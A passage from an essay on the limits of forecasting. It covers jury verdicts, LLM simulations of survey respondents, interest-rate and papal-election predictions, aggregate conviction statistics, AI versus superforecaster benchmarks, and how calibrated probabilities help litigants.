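| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model told the person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given a two-hour interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
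| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% |

Details such as age, race and education added almost nothing to accuracy. The interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers, so less of the remaining error may be avoidable than the 72.8% suggests.

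The results were different when people played games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, whether or not the model had the participant's interview. Participants matched their own earlier choices more closely than the model did, so some of its error is not due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. This is a reason to be careful with simulated jurors, because a verdict has consequences and researchers have mostly tested such simulations on opinions.

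A juror who has listened to evidence for a week probably has a firmer view than someone answering a questionnaire, so the 79.5% figure does not apply directly to trials. But if people change a fifth of their answers in two weeks, the same twelve jurors would probably sometimes reach a different verdict if they could hear a case afresh.

### Interest rates and a pope

Small groups make many other important decisions in private. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has twelve voting members who meet behind closed doors. But it holds eight scheduled meetings a year on nearly the same question, and between meetings its members give speeches about what they are inclined to do. By the day before a meeting, futures traders usually have little doubt about the result. In September 2024, however, they were divided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and leaned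 toward the half-point cut. The committee voted 11 to 1 for the half-point cut.

Forecasts made further ahead are much worse, even when they come from the people who will decide. In December 2021, the median projection of Federal Reserve officials was that the interest rate they set would be 0.9% at the end of 2022, but inflation surged and they had raised it above 4.25% by then. The officials knew their own views as well as anyone could, but they did not know the inflation figures they would be responding to.

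Cardinals choosing a pope reveal very little about how they will vote. On May 8, 2025, the second day of voting, 133 cardinals locked in the Vatican without phones elected Robert Prevost. Prediction markets had put his chance at about 1%. Even the favorite, Vatican secretary of state Pietro Parolin, was below 30%.

The markets gave the conclave's winner only a 1% chance, but the favorite's price was also low, which shows that traders expected a surprise of some kind. If five leading candidates together have a 75% chance and 25 others have 1% each, one conclave in four should elect somebody from the 1% group. A single election is far too little evidence to judge whether the prices were calibrated. The cardinals also choose among many candidates, whereas someone who knows nothing about a trial can be right about half the time by guessing the verdict.

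The interest-rate committee is much easier to forecast on the eve of its decision than the papal conclave. Both are small and vote in secret, so neither feature can explain the difference. But the committee decides the same question repeatedly and tells people what it is thinking. The Supreme Court is somewhere between the two, because the justices reveal some of their doubts at oral argument. In Stiglitz's test, the model's whole lead in picking winners came from the transcripts of those arguments. Juries are more like the conclave. This comparison supports treating verdicts as a special case, but only for forecasts made shortly before the decision. A year ahead, forecasts of interest rates may be as far off as forecasts of jury verdicts.

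### One trial and a thousand

In the 1950s trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied, juries convicted 67% of the time. Suppose that a court system will hold 1,000 trials next year, that each has a 67% chance of ending in a conviction, and that the results are independent. The best forecast for every single trial is a conviction, and it will be wrong about 330 times. The best forecast for the total is 670 convictions. The typical miss, one standard deviation, is

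√(1,000 × 0.67 × 0.33) ≈ 15

so the total will fall between about 640 and 700 some 95% of the time. The forecaster who is wrong about a third of the trials will usually be within about 2% of the total, because unexpected convictions and unexpected acquittals largely cancel out.

Knowing more about each case would improve forecasts of single verdicts much more than the forecast of total convictions. If half of 1,000 trials had a 94% chance of conviction and the other half 40%, the average would still be 67%. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would be right in 77% of trials instead of 67%. The forecast of the total would still be 670 convictions, and its standard deviation would fall only from 15 to 12.

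The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that verdicts are independent. A police scandal that made jurors distrust officers everywhere would lower the chance of conviction in every trial, so the forecasting errors would not cancel out. If the average conviction rate could easily drift by 5 points from one year to the next, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 15 to about 52. Holding more trials would not remove this error, since the drift affects them all. Election forecasts have the same weakness, even though elections add up millions of choices. If the polls underrate one party everywhere, interviewing more people in the same way does not correct the error.

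Conviction rates at trial seem to have changed little since the 1950s. In a partial replication of Kalven and Zeisel's study, juries convicted in 68% of trials from 2000–2001, one percentage point more than in the original. The two samples came from different courts, so the similarity may be partly due to chance.

Combining several measures of one person's life also makes prediction easier. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for composite measures, such as a hardship scale based on questions about hunger, eviction and unpaid bills, and 0.02 for other outcomes. The gap between predicting groups and predicting individuals is widest for length of life. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* explained 1.3% of the variation in when individuals died, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. Life insurers can still plan for the number of deaths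 among a million customers.

Surprising verdicts are no evidence that conviction rates, birth rates or other aggregate figures are hard to forecast. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about sociology, where researchers can estimate a group's average well even if its members vary widely.

### People and machines on the same questions

If forecasters were already close to the limit set by chance, the best people and the best machines should score about the same. In July 2026 that seemed to be happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. Several AI systems were statistically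 indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, had raised three objections a few months earlier in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems answer newer questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. New systems also enter so often that one was bound to beat the human score by luck.

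The July results weaken the objection about data, because Cassi AI led on the questions that call for more judgment. The objection about the old human scores still stands. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

The website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Choosing the best bots mattered as much as choosing the best FantasySCOTUS players had, since a team of all 274 bots trailed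 the professionals by 12 points.

De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents were not close to the best human forecasters a year earlier but now are. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores also support this claim.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit set by chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes this prediction and says a year or two should settle it. Parity between machines and the best people cannot settle it yet, because a machine that is still improving would also match them before passing them. Even if the scores stay level, the reason may be that both work mostly from public information and are missing the same facts, rather than that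 forecasting has reached its limit. A lawyer with a private file might then still do better than either.

### What a better forecaster can still gain

When the remaining error is due to chance, even a perfect forecaster can give only a probability. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) contrasts the return of a comet with the roll of a die, whose result no additional information would reveal. An accurate probability is still useful. Suppose a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 and a trial costs $10,000. Going to trial is worth $50,000 on average. A lawyer who puts the chance at 90% will value the trial at $80,000 and advise the client to refuse an offer of $60,000, which costs the client $10,000 on average. A lawyer who puts the chance at 60% would advise accepting, although neither lawyer could know who would win.

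When forecasts are wrong because information is missing, calibration helps, but finding the missing facts or waiting for them helps more. The Dutch survey data predicted who would have a child better than the register data did, because the survey asked people their plans. In court, a forecaster might similarly hold a mock trial, take a second look at a weak witness, or wait until after oral argument to make the forecast. Combining sources can also help if they contain different facts. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both predictions. Combining several models built on the same data did not improve the predictions, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

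It is often hard to know whether more information would improve a forecast. Agreement among forecasters does not settle the question, because they may share a blind spot, as the three copyright experts did in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. A more practical test is to buy a little more information and see whether the forecasts improve. If several attempts bring no improvement, the next study or consultant is probably not worth the money.

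A client can also limit the risk of an unpredictable verdict without forecasting it any better. Some parties agree before the verdict on a minimum and a maximum payment, so that neither can lose everything because of the jurors they happen to draw. An insurer with a thousand similar claims may not need such an agreement, because its wins and losses largely offset each other. A plaintiff in one of those claims usually has no other case to offset a loss.
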